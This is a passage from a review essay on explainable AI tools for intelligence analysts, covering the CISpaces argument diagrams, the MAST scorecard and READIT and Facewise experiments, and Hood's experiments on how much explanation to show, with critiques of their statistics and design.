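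The network graph, however, provides some evidence that accurate detail about how an assistant stores its data can get in the way of an investigation. Pan displayed the complete structure of its data, including extra points that recorded each person's or phone's part in an event. Several analysts found these points unnecessary. One said the graph was "not too bad" to read after learning to ignore them, and another suggested moving the information onto the lines between people and phones. The researchers planned to hide the extra points in the next version.

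Load could also build up over an investigation. If Pan runs four modules for each of an analyst's 14 questions, it produces 56 descriptions. Many will repeat, and the analyst will soon know them. But a limit on the third question may still affect a conclusion she draws after the fourteenth, when she may have forgotten it. Suppose she ruled out Susan Leech early on because a search stopped after three steps, and then built a case against someone else. Even if every later answer came with a perfect description, she would not be reminded of the earlier gap. Hepenstal and colleagues recognised that explaining single answers was therefore not enough, and proposed to work on a display that would flag a search's constraints wherever they affected a critical stage of the investigation.

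## CISpaces: an assistant that shows its reasoning as a diagram of arguments

CISpaces (Collaborative Intelligence Spaces) links each conclusion to everything it depends on, whereas Pan explains one answer at a time. The analyst draws a diagram of evidence and claims, and the software works out which claims can be accepted together. If a piece of evidence is discredited, the software marks the conclusions that no longer hold as a result.

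Researchers at British and American universities and companies built the prototype with the help of practising analysts. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry paid for the work. *Supporting Reasoning with Different Types of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Norman and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes a later one and reports six analysts' opinions of it.

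### Boxes and links

To find out what such a tool should do, the researchers held a three-hour focus group with five experienced analysts from an international agency. They already worked by argument. One analyst would propose an explanation, colleagues would try to refute it, and the final report would mention the alternatives that had failed. The analysts cared about where information came from, but above all they wanted a new tool to save them time.

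In CISpaces, reports arrive in one part of the screen and the analyst drags the useful ones into a workspace, where they become information boxes. She types her own inferences into claim boxes, so the diagram separates information from judgement, as Directive 203 requires. A green "Pro-link" runs from one or more boxes to a conclusion they support, and a red "Con-link" runs from a box to one it contradicts.

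Two American analysts helped write the researchers' example scenario. In the fictional city of Kish, livestock and people are falling ill, and a pumping station has exploded. Bacteria in the water might have reacted with chlorine and released an explosive gas. Or someone might have planted a bomb containing toxic chemicals, which poisoned the water. The analyst has to work out whether it was an accident or an attack.

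### Standard patterns and their critical questions

Analysts can label a Pro-link with an argumentation scheme, a template for a common kind of argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which point to the places where arguments of that kind tend to fail. These three are among the schemes in CISpaces:

| Scheme | Example from Kish | A critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | An aid organisation's laboratory reports toxic bacteria, so the water supply contains them | Is the laboratory an expert in this field? |
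| Cause to effect | The emergency services handed out bad supplies, so people fell ill | Could something else have caused the illness? |
| Identifying who acted | The suspect was at the pumping station, so she planted the bomb | Did planting the bomb require being there? |

If the analyst selects the first question, CISpaces adds a box with the negative answer, "The laboratory is not an expert source", and draws a Con-link from that box to the argument. The conclusion about bacteria then has no support until she finds a reason to trust the laboratory. In the Kish diagram, leaving that question unanswered eliminates two of the three hypotheses.

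This makes a doubt hard to ignore once the analyst has raised it. But if she never selects the question, CISpaces adds no box and the conclusion stands, so an unexamined claim looks the same on the screen as one whose objections have all been answered.

Critical questions produce three kinds of attack. Some attack a premise, for example by questioning whether the laboratory really reported bacteria. Some attack a conclusion by offering a rival, such as gas instead of a bomb. Others attack an unstated assumption by naming an exception, such as an unreliable source. CISpaces treats an exception as a one-way attack, because the original argument contains no reason to think the source reliable. It treats rival conclusions as attacking each other.

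There is some evidence that such patterns help people think. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), Murukannaiah and colleagues combined them with structured analytical techniques in 2015 and improved an analyst's critical thinking. The handbook also notes that the patterns cannot fully model how a hypothesis changes as new information arrives. A CISpaces user can add the information and run the evaluation again, but to see why last month's judgement was different, a reader needs the record of earlier versions as well as the new diagram.

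### Attaching the origin of a claim

CISpaces attaches provenance, the record of sources and processing steps, to every box. It stores this record as a graph of documents, activities and the people responsible for them. One claim in the Kish diagram is that emergency crews may be using local water. The graph for that claim shows that a safety coordinator wrote a crisis report from field observations and water samples, an officer of an aid organisation extracted the key points, and an analyst called Joe imported them.

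To save analysts from reading the whole graph for every box, CISpaces searches it for three patterns: how someone produced the information, which primary sources they used, and which request they were answering. The analyst can then turn a pattern into an argument for or against the claim. In the example, the dates show that the crisis report is a year old, so it is probably irrelevant to the current illness. Once the analyst enters this objection, the claim about local water no longer holds, and neither does the explanation that depends on it. The number of hypotheses drops from three to two, and one of those two no longer explains why people are ill.

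In this example, the graph only gives the analyst the chance to spot the problem with the date herself. Toniolo and colleagues suggest that software could check timeliness automatically.

CISpaces can also turn answers from the public into arguments. Suppose ten residents of Kish report on their tap water. Under a rule the researchers invented, an average temperature of 20°C or more is evidence of contamination, and clear water is evidence against it. The average is 21.1°C and six of the ten describe their water as clear, so the evidence is inconclusive. With a threshold of 22°C, both results would have been evidence against contamination. The diagram shows how the software used the threshold, but not whether 20°C was a sensible choice.

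### A ship, a signal and a satellite image

The method for deciding which claims stand comes from a theory of argumentation that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The result depends only on which arguments attack which, not on what the arguments are about.

Return to the two landing ships that disappeared from Dorrin during the cloudy days. Suppose the Sorn analyst thinks that one of them went north to a repair yard at Velm. She enters three arguments:

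- **A:** The ship entered Velm, because its transponder reported that position.
- **B:** Someone faked the transponder signal. This attacks A.
- **C:** A satellite image shows the ship at the reported position, so the signal was genuine. This attacks B.

*CISpaces.org* (Cerutti, Norman and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms the software applies. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. The set defends a member if, for every argument that attacks that member, some member of the set attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. CISpaces presents each preferred extension to the analyst as one hypothesis.

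Three arguments can form eight sets, including the empty one:

| Set | Conflict-free? | Defends every member? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | Yes, as it has none | Yes |
| A | Yes | No, nothing answers B | No |
| B | Yes | No, nothing answers C | No |
| C | Yes | Yes, nothing attacks C | Yes |
| A and B | No | | No |
| B and C | No | | No |
| A and C | Yes | Yes, C answers B | Yes |
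| A, B and C | No | | No |

The largest admissible set contains A and C, so this is the only preferred extension. Checking the arguments one at a time gives the same result. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted. C attacks B, so B is rejected. Only B attacks A, so A is accepted too.

Now suppose the analyst discovers that the image dates from last month and withdraws C. Nothing attacks B any more, so B is accepted, A is rejected, and the preferred extension contains only B. CISpaces changes A's mark from a green V for "supported" to a red X for "unsupported", even though she hasn't edited A or B.

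The red mark means that the diagram no longer contains a good reason to think the ship went to Velm, though it may still have gone there. The box recording the signal stays green because nobody disputes that the signal arrived. If the draft report on Sorn assumes that the missing ships went for repair, the analyst can now see that the diagram no longer supports that assumption for one of them.

The direction of a link matters as well as its existence, and one extra arrow can make a firm result uncertain without any change in the evidence. "Someone faked the signal" and "the signal was genuine" contradict each other, so the analyst might reasonably draw Con-links both ways between B and C. With C back in the diagram, there would then be two preferred extensions, one containing A and C and the other only B. CISpaces would show both as hypotheses. It would also offer a cautious view that accepts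 only arguments found in every preferred extension, which would leave all three claims undecided.

### What six analysts thought of it

For the 2023 evaluation, Toniolo and colleagues recruited six expert analysts from Britain and the United States, none of whom had been in the focus group. The analysts watched a ten-minute video of someone building an analysis in CISpaces but did not use it themselves. They then answered 35 questions on a five-point scale and 17 open questions in writing.

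The median answer to most questions about CISpaces was above neutral. The analysts generally agreed that it was relevant to their work and could make analyses more robust. They were less convinced that it would save them time when trying to understand events, though the median was still positive. Most had come across argument-mapping tools before, but few used them regularly in their current jobs.

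In their written answers, the analysts mainly valued being able to see how a colleague had reasoned. Analyst D liked that other people could follow and build on a documented argument. Analyst B thought that seeing the support for each hypothesis would help in choosing one. Analyst E called CISpaces a "forcing function" because it makes people structure their analysis. When asked what makes an analysis robust, Analyst F answered, "Audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed."

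All six considered provenance very important, as long as nobody could edit the record and it stayed out of the way until someone asked for it. Analyst A described how several versions of one report can look like separate pieces of information, which is the problem with the two reports of cancelled leave in the Sorn file. CISpaces would store the origin of both, but each of its three searches examines only one item's history. The analyst would still have to compare the two histories to see that they start with the same person.

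The analysts also thought asking the public could provide useful information, but some worried about unreliable contributors and misinformation. All the analysts wanted CISpaces to write a report from the finished diagram.

Time was the main burden. Analyst B, who had only watched a video, guessed that writing out the boxes and building the diagrams "will increase the time required tenfold". Analyst A thought CISpaces might be better for training. Others suggested using it for long-term strategic work, or for complex problems that involve many analysts. All six said that users would need a training module and a manual. They also raised concerns about security restrictions on sharing, limited bandwidth and compatibility with existing systems.

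Toniolo and colleagues attribute the drawbacks to the interface and the lack of integration with other systems, rather than to the underlying AI methods. That seems too generous to the methods. Better integration could import reports automatically, but someone would still have to write down each inference and link it to its premises. The method can't evaluate an argument that nobody has entered, so it requires the effort that Analyst B objected to.

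The researchers also fitted a statistical model to find out which opinions led analysts to intend to use CISpaces. Oddly, after adjusting for other opinions, the model showed that analysts who found CISpaces easier to use found it less useful. Without the adjustment, the two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.59. The model is less informative than the written comments because it used three factors to predict usefulness ratings from only six people, which leaves almost no information for separating a real effect from chance. Toniolo and colleagues blame the small sample and call their observations tentative.

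The terms "opacity" and "inappropriate trust" come from a summary of the paper by a computer security laboratory at the University of Brescia, where Cerutti works. The summary describes the paper as examining how tools can support analysts without creating these problems. The questionnaire had no questions about either problem, and none of the analysts' published answers mention them. The analysts agreed that CISpaces might increase their confidence in the accuracy of their work, but the study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether greater confidence would be justified. It also didn't test for over-reliance.

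### A valid diagram can still be wrong

CISpaces faithfully explains its own calculation. The marks follow from the boxes and links on the screen, so a patient analyst could check them by hand. This is an advantage over a neural ranker that relies on a separate program to explain it.

But the calculation starts from the claims as entered. If the satellite image shows a different ship of the same class, C is false, yet CISpaces will still mark A as supported. The diagram helps a reviewer find the weak point by showing that everything depends on the image, but she still has to examine the image itself.

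Missing objections are harder to find. If the Sorn analyst never considers that someone might fake a signal, she won't enter B, and A will stand even without an image. Taveria's navy would probably try to deceive her in a way she hadn't considered. Standard critical questions help with familiar problems, such as a source who lacks expertise, but may not cover a deception designed for one occasion.

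The diagram may also misrepresent how the analyst reached her view. She could decide on Monday that the ships went for repair and draw a tidy argument for it on Thursday. CISpaces would evaluate the diagram correctly, and a reviewer could still criticise the argument, but the audit trail would record a justification written after the decision.

The calculation also ignores how strong each argument is. Toniolo and colleagues left out rules for preferring one argument over another, partly to limit the training that analysts would need. Suppose ten independent sources each support the claim that the ship entered Velm, and one anonymous message denies it. If the analyst draws a Con-link from the message to the claim and nothing attacks the message, the software rejects the claim, however many sources support it. She can fix this by attacking the message as unreliable, but she has to know that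 the software won't weigh the supporting sources against it.

For the same reason, CISpaces can't supply the likelihood that Directive 203 requires. Its labels "supported", "unsupported" and "undecided" don't translate into terms such as "unlikely" or "very likely". *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar assistant that gives its conclusion a probability. Its report also lists the main arguments on each side, the assumptions and the missing information. This is closer to what the defence official needs, though the probability depends on further judgements about how strong each piece of evidence is.

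### Having software draw the diagram

To save analysts time, CISpaces.org, the 2018 successor, fills in some of the diagram's boxes automatically. It extracts short factual statements from social media, groups them by how often people mention them and links each one to the original post. It also writes a report from the finished diagram. Cerutti and colleagues demonstrated it with about 400 real posts from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, replacing words so that the posts appeared to describe a virus outbreak and riots. Some of the original posts falsely claimed that the New York Stock Exchange was flooded. A rumour that many people repeat would rise in a list ordered by mentions, so analysts need the link back to the original post.

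CISpaces.org imports these statements one at a time, and the analyst still draws the links between them. Cerutti and colleagues hoped that later versions would import whole pieces of argument that software had found in text. Language models make this more practical, because they can draft claims, links and objections from ordinary reports. An analyst who starts from a draft would type much less, and the model might suggest an objection she had missed, such as that a signal could have been faked.

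However, she would then have to check links she had not thought through herself. If a model got 95 per cent of links right and its errors were independent, a conclusion that depended on a chain of five links would have a 23 per cent chance of resting on at least one wrong link (1 − 0.95⁵). CISpaces would correctly evaluate the faulty diagram as drawn, and its green marks might make the draft look more reliable than it was.

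An analyst who draws the diagram by hand has to decide what each piece of evidence supports, which is what Analyst E valued. An experiment could test how much of that benefit remains when a model draws the diagram. One group would build diagrams from a set of reports, and another would correct drafts containing a few planted errors, such as a reversed link or two boxes with the same origin. Researchers would compare how long each group took, how many errors remained in the finished diagrams, and whether the analysts could explain their conclusions with the screen off.

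## READIT: an assistant designed from the intelligence community's own standards

Directive 203 sets nine tradecraft standards for what analysts should show in a report. In 2019 a team from American government and industry turned these standards into a checklist for rating AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). A team led by researchers at Arizona State University then used MAST to design READIT, the Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks, which sorts and summarises news reports. They built one version to earn high MAST ratings and another to earn low ones, and gave them to working analysts. The analysts rated the high-scoring version much better but wrote no better reports with it.

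The researchers reported this experiment in 2023. It tested software that groups and summarises documents, not a language-model assistant that answers questions.

### Nine standards become nine ratings

An exchange programme between government and companies produced the checklist and published it in the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Ai phase II* (2019). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) explains how it works and applies it to three existing tools. A rater scores the system on each criterion as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent).

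The table lists the criteria as questions, worded much like those that Salehi, Ba and colleagues later put to users in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023). It also gives the scores for two of the three tools. ACT matches chat messages to objects that a video system is tracking. WATCHMAN searches, links and maps material from more than 30 kinds of source.

| Criterion | Question about the system | ACT | WATCHMAN |
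|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Can it identify the sources and methods behind a result? | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Can it show how uncertain a result is, and why? | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | Can it separate its results from the underlying data? | 1 | 3 |
| Alternatives | Can it offer and assess other plausible results? | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance | Does it give users useful information and insight? | 2 | 3 |
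| Logic | Can it help users understand how it got a result? | 2 | 3 |
| Change | Can it show whether a result differs from earlier ones? | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Are its judgements as accurate as the information allows? | 3 | 2 |
| Visualisation | Do its charts and images make the result clearer? | 2 | 3 |
| Total, of 27 | | 17 | 25 |

Blasch and colleagues based the scores on earlier user tests and offer them only as illustrations. They don't think ACT's zero matters much, because people watching live video have little time to weigh alternatives. They leave each user to decide what score is good enough.

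That is sensible, but it makes the total hard to use. A tool that scored 0 for sourcing and 3 for everything else would get 24, while one that scored 2 throughout would get 18. The Sorn analyst couldn't use the first tool's results, because she couldn't say where they came from. Some of the reasons for the scores are also doubtful. WATCHMAN earned its 3 for logic because it uses "high-order Bayesian methods", which may be sound but would not help most analysts understand a result.

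### One criterion, from the standard to a rating

The directive requires analysts to separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Blasch and colleagues apply this to software by treating the reports, sentences and words a system works from as the intelligence, and the topics, titles and summaries it produces as its judgements. They treat the choice of training data and model as its assumptions.

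The one-line summary of the Sorn file is "activity consistent with preparation for an amphibious landing". If it appears alone, the analyst can't tell whether a source used the word "preparation" or the software supplied it, so she might rate the assistant "poor" for distinguishing its sources' words from its own.

Blasch and colleagues describe an assistant that would earn a "good" rating. It would state how many reports its summary came from and link to them. It would also come with three documents: a datasheet on the assumptions behind the choice of data, a model card on the type of model and its assumptions, and a factsheet with a statement of purpose.

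This criterion has no description of "excellent", but *PADTHAI-MM*, by READIT's designers, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), lists what they aimed for at the top of the scale. One aim was a system that states the assumptions it used to fill gaps in thin or noisy reporting. For Sorn, that might be the note "Assumes the two missing ships are still in Taveria's waters." This would help the analyst more than a model card, because it concerns the judgement she has to make this week.

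### From a target rating to a design

PADTHAI-MM stands for "Principles-based Approach for Designing Trustworthy, Human-centered AI using MAST Methodology". It consists of a preliminary step and nine main ones:

| Step | What the design team does | What happened with READIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Interviews and surveys stakeholders to find work that AI could help with | Chose social media monitoring after consulting intelligence specialists |
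| 1 | Divides the work into tasks and sets limits on errors | Planned to find posts, measure their influence and summarise them |
| 2 | Sets a target rating for each criterion | Aimed for "excellent" in one version and "fair" in the other |
| 3 | Proposes features and estimates which criteria each one serves | One member drafted features with ratings, and the team debated them |
| 4 | Combines features into mockups | Drew two mockups around a story about a new US consulate in London |
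| 5 | Asks outsiders, ideally stakeholders, to rate the mockups | Showed 43 online participants a recorded walk-through |
| 6 | Compares ratings with targets, then keeps, revises or drops each design | Replaced the design with READIT 2.0 |
| 7 | Builds a working prototype | Built both versions of READIT 2.0 |
| 8 | Has likely users work with the prototype and rate it | Tested it with 23 analysts |
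| 9 | Decides whether to revise it again or put it into service | Stopped, because READIT was for research |

Suppose the team behind the Sorn assistant wants a rating of "good" for sourcing, but outsiders rate its mockup "fair". The team's notes from step 3 show that only one feature, a line with the date range, was meant to address sourcing. The team returns to steps 3 and 4, adds a link from each sentence to its source report and asks for new ratings. If the mockup had also failed at its basic tasks, the team would return to step 1 and reconsider what the assistant is for. If a prototype gets low ratings, the team repeats steps 7 and 8.

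READIT didn't follow that route. Its mockups did well at step 5, where the version with more information got significantly higher ratings on all nine criteria except relevance. The team redesigned it anyway because of two problems the scorecard hadn't revealed: pilot participants and stakeholders doubted that it could become a credible working tool, and no suitable set of social media posts existed to test it on.

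Ratings did lead to changes later, when the team rated its own plans for READIT 2.0, giving a yes or no for each criterion and feature. To meet its targets, the team added information about the software and a chart of topics to one version and removed functions from the other. The designers gave these ratings themselves, so the case doesn't show a low rating from users leading to a better design.

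### READIT's two versions

READIT 2.0 sorts a large collection of news reports into topics and summarises the reports. An analyst looks through the topics for signs of a threat. The High-MAST version adds background information and explanations. The Low-MAST version keeps what an analyst needs to finish the task, and its designers meant it to resemble a black box.

| Feature | High-MAST | Low-MAST |
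|---|---|---|
| Reports | Summary and full original text | Title and summary only |
| Topic chart | Bubbles that open to show top terms and sample reports | None |
| Topic similarity grid | Numerical scores; the user can put related topics together | Shades of blue with no numbers; fixed order |
| Timeline | Clickable | Static |
| Filters | By topic and by place | None described |
| Documents tab | Descriptions of the sources; similar searches by other agencies | None |
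| About tab | Models, training data, possible biases, test results and recommended uses | None |

Several of these features aren't explanations. The full text is evidence that analysts need to check the summaries, and the filters are a convenience. The About tab comes closest to what people usually mean by explaining an AI system, although it describes how the system works in general, not why it produced a particular summary.

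The High-MAST version meets some criteria only in a mostly superficial way. In the directive, an alternative is a rival hypothesis, such as an exercise instead of an invasion, but in READIT it is the same grid of topics in a different order. To show change from earlier analysis, READIT lists similar searches by other agencies, and it may judge similarity by the number or average length of the documents. The Sorn analyst would not learn from any of this that last month's judgement was "very unlikely".

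READIT shows two scores to address uncertainty. One is the tf-idf score, which picks out words typical of a topic. A common version multiplies the number of times a word appears by the logarithm of (all documents ÷ documents containing the word). Suppose "port" appears in 500 of 1,000 reports and "hospital" in 10. Using base-10 logarithms, three mentions of "port" score about 0.9 and three of "hospital" score 6.

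Cosine similarity compares two topics by treating their word scores as vectors, a and b. It multiplies the vectors item by item, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths: (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|). If one topic scores 3 for "ship" and 4 for "marines", and another scores 4 and 3, the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

These scores measure how people used words, although READIT's description presents them as measures of certainty. Reports on last autumn's exercise at Dorrin would share most of their vocabulary with reports on this month's ships, so they would score close to 1, even though the analyst's main problem is to tell an exercise from an attack.

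### Twenty-three analysts look for a plot

Salehi and colleagues recruited 25 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, and 23 finished. More than half had at least six years' experience. The researchers assigned 11 at random to the High-MAST version and 12 to the Low-MAST version, and ran the sessions by video call.

The analysts had to find a terrorist threat in the fictional city of Vastopolis. The news reports came from a 2011 research competition with a known solution, and they included false trails pointing to other plausible causes. To make the task feel risky, the researchers told the analysts that the previous agent had failed and been demoted. The analysts watched a training video, passed a quiz, and had about an hour to investigate and write a 250-word report. Four researchers scored each report against the solution.

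Afterwards the analysts rated READIT on the nine criteria, now on a scale of 1 to 4, and filled in two trust questionnaires. One covers general trust in automation, and the other covers a system's purpose (why people built it), process (how it works) and performance (how well it works).

Salehi and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes for the group differences, so the last column gives effect sizes calculated from their means and standard deviations. Each is the difference between the group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and a minus sign means that the Low-MAST group had the higher mean.

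| Measure | High-MAST | Low-MAST | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 | 0.7 |
| Second trust questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 | 0.6 |
| – its purpose items | 4.09 | 2.77 | 0.013 | 1.1 |
| – its process items | 4.76 | 4.48 | 0.669 | 0.2 |
| – its performance items | 4.85 | 3.93 | 0.126 | 0.7 |
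| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| Perceived risk (1 to 5) | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Perceived benefit (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.303 | 0.4 |
| Usability (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.90 | 0.248 | −0.5 |
| Score for the written report | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 | −0.3 |

The High-MAST group gave significantly higher ratings on all of the nine criteria except uncertainty, relevance and visualisation. Its average rating per criterion was 3.1, or "good", though the designers had aimed for "excellent". The Low-MAST group averaged 2.2, close to the target of "fair". Cohen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that READIT had met its MAST objectives.

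Neither trust questionnaire as a whole showed a significant difference. With groups this small, an effect had to be about 1.2 or larger for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so it could easily have missed a real rise in trust of 0.7. But the results table has 12 measures besides the MAST ratings, so some low p-values could have arisen by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.004, and the findings on purpose, credibility and risk are then no longer significant. The correction is a little too strict because the measures overlap, but the only solid difference between the groups is in how they filled in the scorecard.

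Surprisingly, trust based on understanding the process barely differed between the groups, even though much of what the High-MAST version added was about how READIT worked.

On report quality, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.1 points in favour of the Low-MAST version to 1.1 in favour of the High-MAST version, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement or a serious loss. Salehi and colleagues suggest one way the extra features might have done harm. Bigger bubbles in the topic chart meant more normal topics, but some analysts looking for something abnormal may have taken them for more important ones.

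The two papers give different times for the same experiment. Salehi and colleagues report average response times of 274 seconds with the High-MAST version and 214 with the Low-MAST version, which is not a significant difference. Cohen and colleagues, in their summary of the experiment, say that the High-MAST group took ten minutes longer on average. The 274 seconds can hardly cover the whole task, because investigating a plot and writing it up would take longer than that.

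One paper also describes a model called BERT, whose outputs the researchers improved by hand, while the other describes PEGASUS, a model for writing summaries. If people did edit the summaries, an About tab that described only the models would have given analysts an incomplete account of where the text came from.

### The same scorecard at the airport

A larger experiment in the same 2023 paper tested whether MAST works outside intelligence analysis. It used Facewise, which compares a traveller's identity photo with a photo from the checkpoint and recommends "same" or "different". Salehi and colleagues tested two versions with 146 airport security officers, 73 for each. The High-MAST version showed a confidence level, warnings, details of the training images and the facial features behind each recommendation.

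Each officer judged 80 pairs of photos. Half were hard, and many of those showed siblings. The officers answered before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer.

The High-MAST group gave higher ratings on all nine criteria. Its general trust was also higher, at 4.62 against 4.18, an effect of about 0.4, but the other trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. The High-MAST group got 77 per cent of the pairs right and the Low-MAST group 75 per cent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.097). The High-MAST group also took significantly longer over each pair, by two seconds.

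The algorithm alone was right on about 60 per cent of the hard pairs and more than 95 per cent of the easy ones. An officer who accepted every recommendation would have got at least 62 of the 80 pairs right (24 hard and 38 easy), or about 78 per cent. Trained officers using the better-explained system did no better.

Every pair had a known answer, so the researchers could have counted how often officers gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation, which would be a direct sign of over-reliance. They left it to future work to examine whether trust matched the system's reliability. Cohen and colleagues mention a later analysis of the face-matching task, which found that how people interact with the AI helps explain when such features improve decisions.

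In both experiments, people who gave a system high MAST ratings also tended to trust it. Differences in MAST ratings accounted for 31 to 37 per cent of the variation in trust scores for Facewise and about 60 per cent for READIT. This is some evidence that the scorecard and the questionnaires measure related attitudes. But each person filled in all the forms in one sitting, and someone who liked the system would probably rate it highly on every one.

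### What earns a high rating

Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm and made the same kinds of error, but officers rated the High-MAST version more accurate, at 2.82 against 2.42. The gap was wider for READIT, at 3.18 against 1.92, though neither paper suggests that the two versions produced different summaries. For accuracy, the High-MAST description mentioned test results and full documents for checking. People gave credit for these signs of accuracy, so an agency that bought software on such ratings could pay for a better description of the software without getting fewer errors.

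An obvious criticism is that a system built to score well on MAST can be expected to do so. Salehi and colleagues reply that the ratings came from users rather than the designers, and so show that the criteria mean something to people outside the team. The questionnaire weakens this reply because it described the relevant feature beside each question, so users were not rating only what they had noticed themselves. Analysts with the Low-MAST version read that READIT "is not able to show alternative results" before rating how well it did so, and gave it 1.25. The High-MAST group read that READIT could reorder its grid and gave it 2.91. This was the largest gap on any criterion, even though reordering the grid offers no rival hypothesis.

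An analyst could therefore give READIT credit for an About tab without opening it. The software logged clicks, but neither paper reports how many analysts opened the tab or how long they spent there. Scoring a tool on whether documentation exists encourages designers to write it but not to find out whether anyone reads it.

Cohen and colleagues' attempt to work out which features mattered for trust has the same gap. They put the analysts' ratings of MAST items in a matrix **P**. A second matrix, **F**, has a 1 wherever the design team decided that a feature served an item and a 0 elsewhere. The product, **T** = **PF**, contains a score for each feature based on each analyst's ratings. Suppose an analyst rates one item 2 and another 3. If the team had linked the About tab to both items and the timeline only to the second, the tab scores 5 and the timeline 3, whether or not the analyst used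 either.

The researchers then condensed these scores with principal component analysis, which combines measures that vary together, and used the results to predict trust. The About tab was the strongest feature for trust based on purpose, with a coefficient of 0.68. That figure depends on the team's view of what the tab was for, so it can't show that the tab raised anyone's trust.

Comparing the two versions directly doesn't isolate the About tab's effect either, because they differ in at least seven features. Some features might have partly offset others. If full texts had raised report scores by half a point and the bubble chart had lowered them by one, the High-MAST group would have ended up half a point behind, as it did. Testing seven features in every combination would require 128 versions (2⁷). A more practical experiment would test two features, such as full texts and the About tab,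 using one version with both, one with neither, and one with each feature alone. If the researchers also planted errors in some summaries, they could see which version helped analysts catch them.

### MAST and language models

Two of the READIT researchers lead MEGAWATT, an Arizona State University project to apply MAST to ChatGPT. *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security*, a page from CAOE, the university's homeland security research centre, describes their plan to rate ChatGPT's answers on tasks such as summarising text, picking out key details and building timelines. They also want to know whether including a few worked examples in the prompt improves the answers, and whether holding a conversation makes people trust the system more, which MAST doesn't cover. The undated page gives no results, and a brief search found no published ones, so it is unclear whether anyone has completed a MAST evaluation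 of a language-model assistant since 2025.

Such an evaluation would have to address a weakness in the logic criterion, which measures how well a system helps users understand how it derived a result. Raters who saw only a language model's fluent account of its reasons would probably score it highly, so they would also need to test whether the account is faithful, for example by deleting the passage it cites and checking whether the result changes.

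## Experiments on how much explanation to show and who should choose

The READIT experiment changed too many features at once to show whether analysts need more explanation or less. Stephen Hood tested the amount of explanation more directly in *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023). Hood, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, ran four experiments during a fellowship at National Intelligence University in 2020–21.

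According to Hood's summary, experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable. They were also more accurate when they could choose the level of explanation, whichever level they picked. They said they relied more on the more explainable advice, but they did not. Self-assessed experts engaged with the AI reluctantly, and self-assessed non-experts accepted more advice when its presentation kept changing.

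These findings would be very useful to designers, but the monograph's own appendices contradict some of them and weaken others.

### Counting cars with a number or a table

Hood asked 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence to count the four-door sedans in four satellite images. The analysts averaged about eight years' experience and took part without pay. The images were blurry, and two-door cars and hatchbacks were easy to mistake for sedans. Two imagery analysts had worked out the correct counts beforehand.

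Hood told participants that an AI agent would count the cars too, and randomly assigned them one of two formats for its advice. In the "low explainability" format, they saw a single number, such as 4. In the "high explainability" format, they saw a table of six statistical models with figures for vehicle length, shadows, angles and so on. In Hood's example, the models estimated 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 sedans. The table also gave each model's Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two scores that weigh a model's fit to its data against its complexity. Participants had to find the model with the lowest scores and read off its estimate, which was again 4.

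The table therefore took more work to read but gave the same answer. It didn't mark the cars that the AI had counted, though doing so would have let an analyst check the number against the image. Parts of the monograph call the formats "low complexity" and "high complexity". Those labels, or "plain" and "detailed", describe the formats better than "explainability" does. Hood made up the output in both formats rather than using a real AI, so the table could not faithfully explain how an AI had reached its answer.

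He drew the AI's recommendations at random from a range centred on the correct count, so they were right on average but could be far off for any one image.

Among the 47 analysts who finished, those with the detailed format miscounted by an average of 3.9 cars, against 6.1 for those with the plain format (p = 0.03). Hood reports an effect size of 3.35, which would mean the two groups' scores hardly overlapped. He appears to have divided the difference by the standard errors, which measure uncertainty about the averages, when he should have used the spread between people. The test statistic implies an effect of about 0.7, which is still considerable.

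Both groups got random numbers, so better advice can't explain the improvement. The six estimates may have helped because they disagreed. An analyst who sees estimates ranging from 4 to 26 has good reason to count the cars carefully herself, whereas a single estimate of 4 looks certain. If so, six estimates without the other statistics would have worked just as well, but Hood didn't test that.

### What people said about their reliance

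Afterwards, Hood asked the analysts to rate statements such as "I relied on the AI Agent's recommendations" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.7 with the plain format and 3.4 with the detailed one (p = 0.06). This difference is small and in the opposite direction to the one in his summary.

Hood measured actual reliance by how far each answer was from the AI's number. The average distance was 6.0 cars with the plain format and 5.0 with the detailed one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26).

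This measure doesn't separate reliance from skill. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans and the AI suggests 24. One analyst ignores the advice and correctly counts 20, 4 away from the AI's count. Another counts 12, sees the advice and changes her answer to 18, 6 away. Hood's measure would rate the analyst who ignored the AI as more reliant on it. The experiment with Facewise, the airport face-matching system, avoided this problem by recording people's answers before and after they saw the advice.

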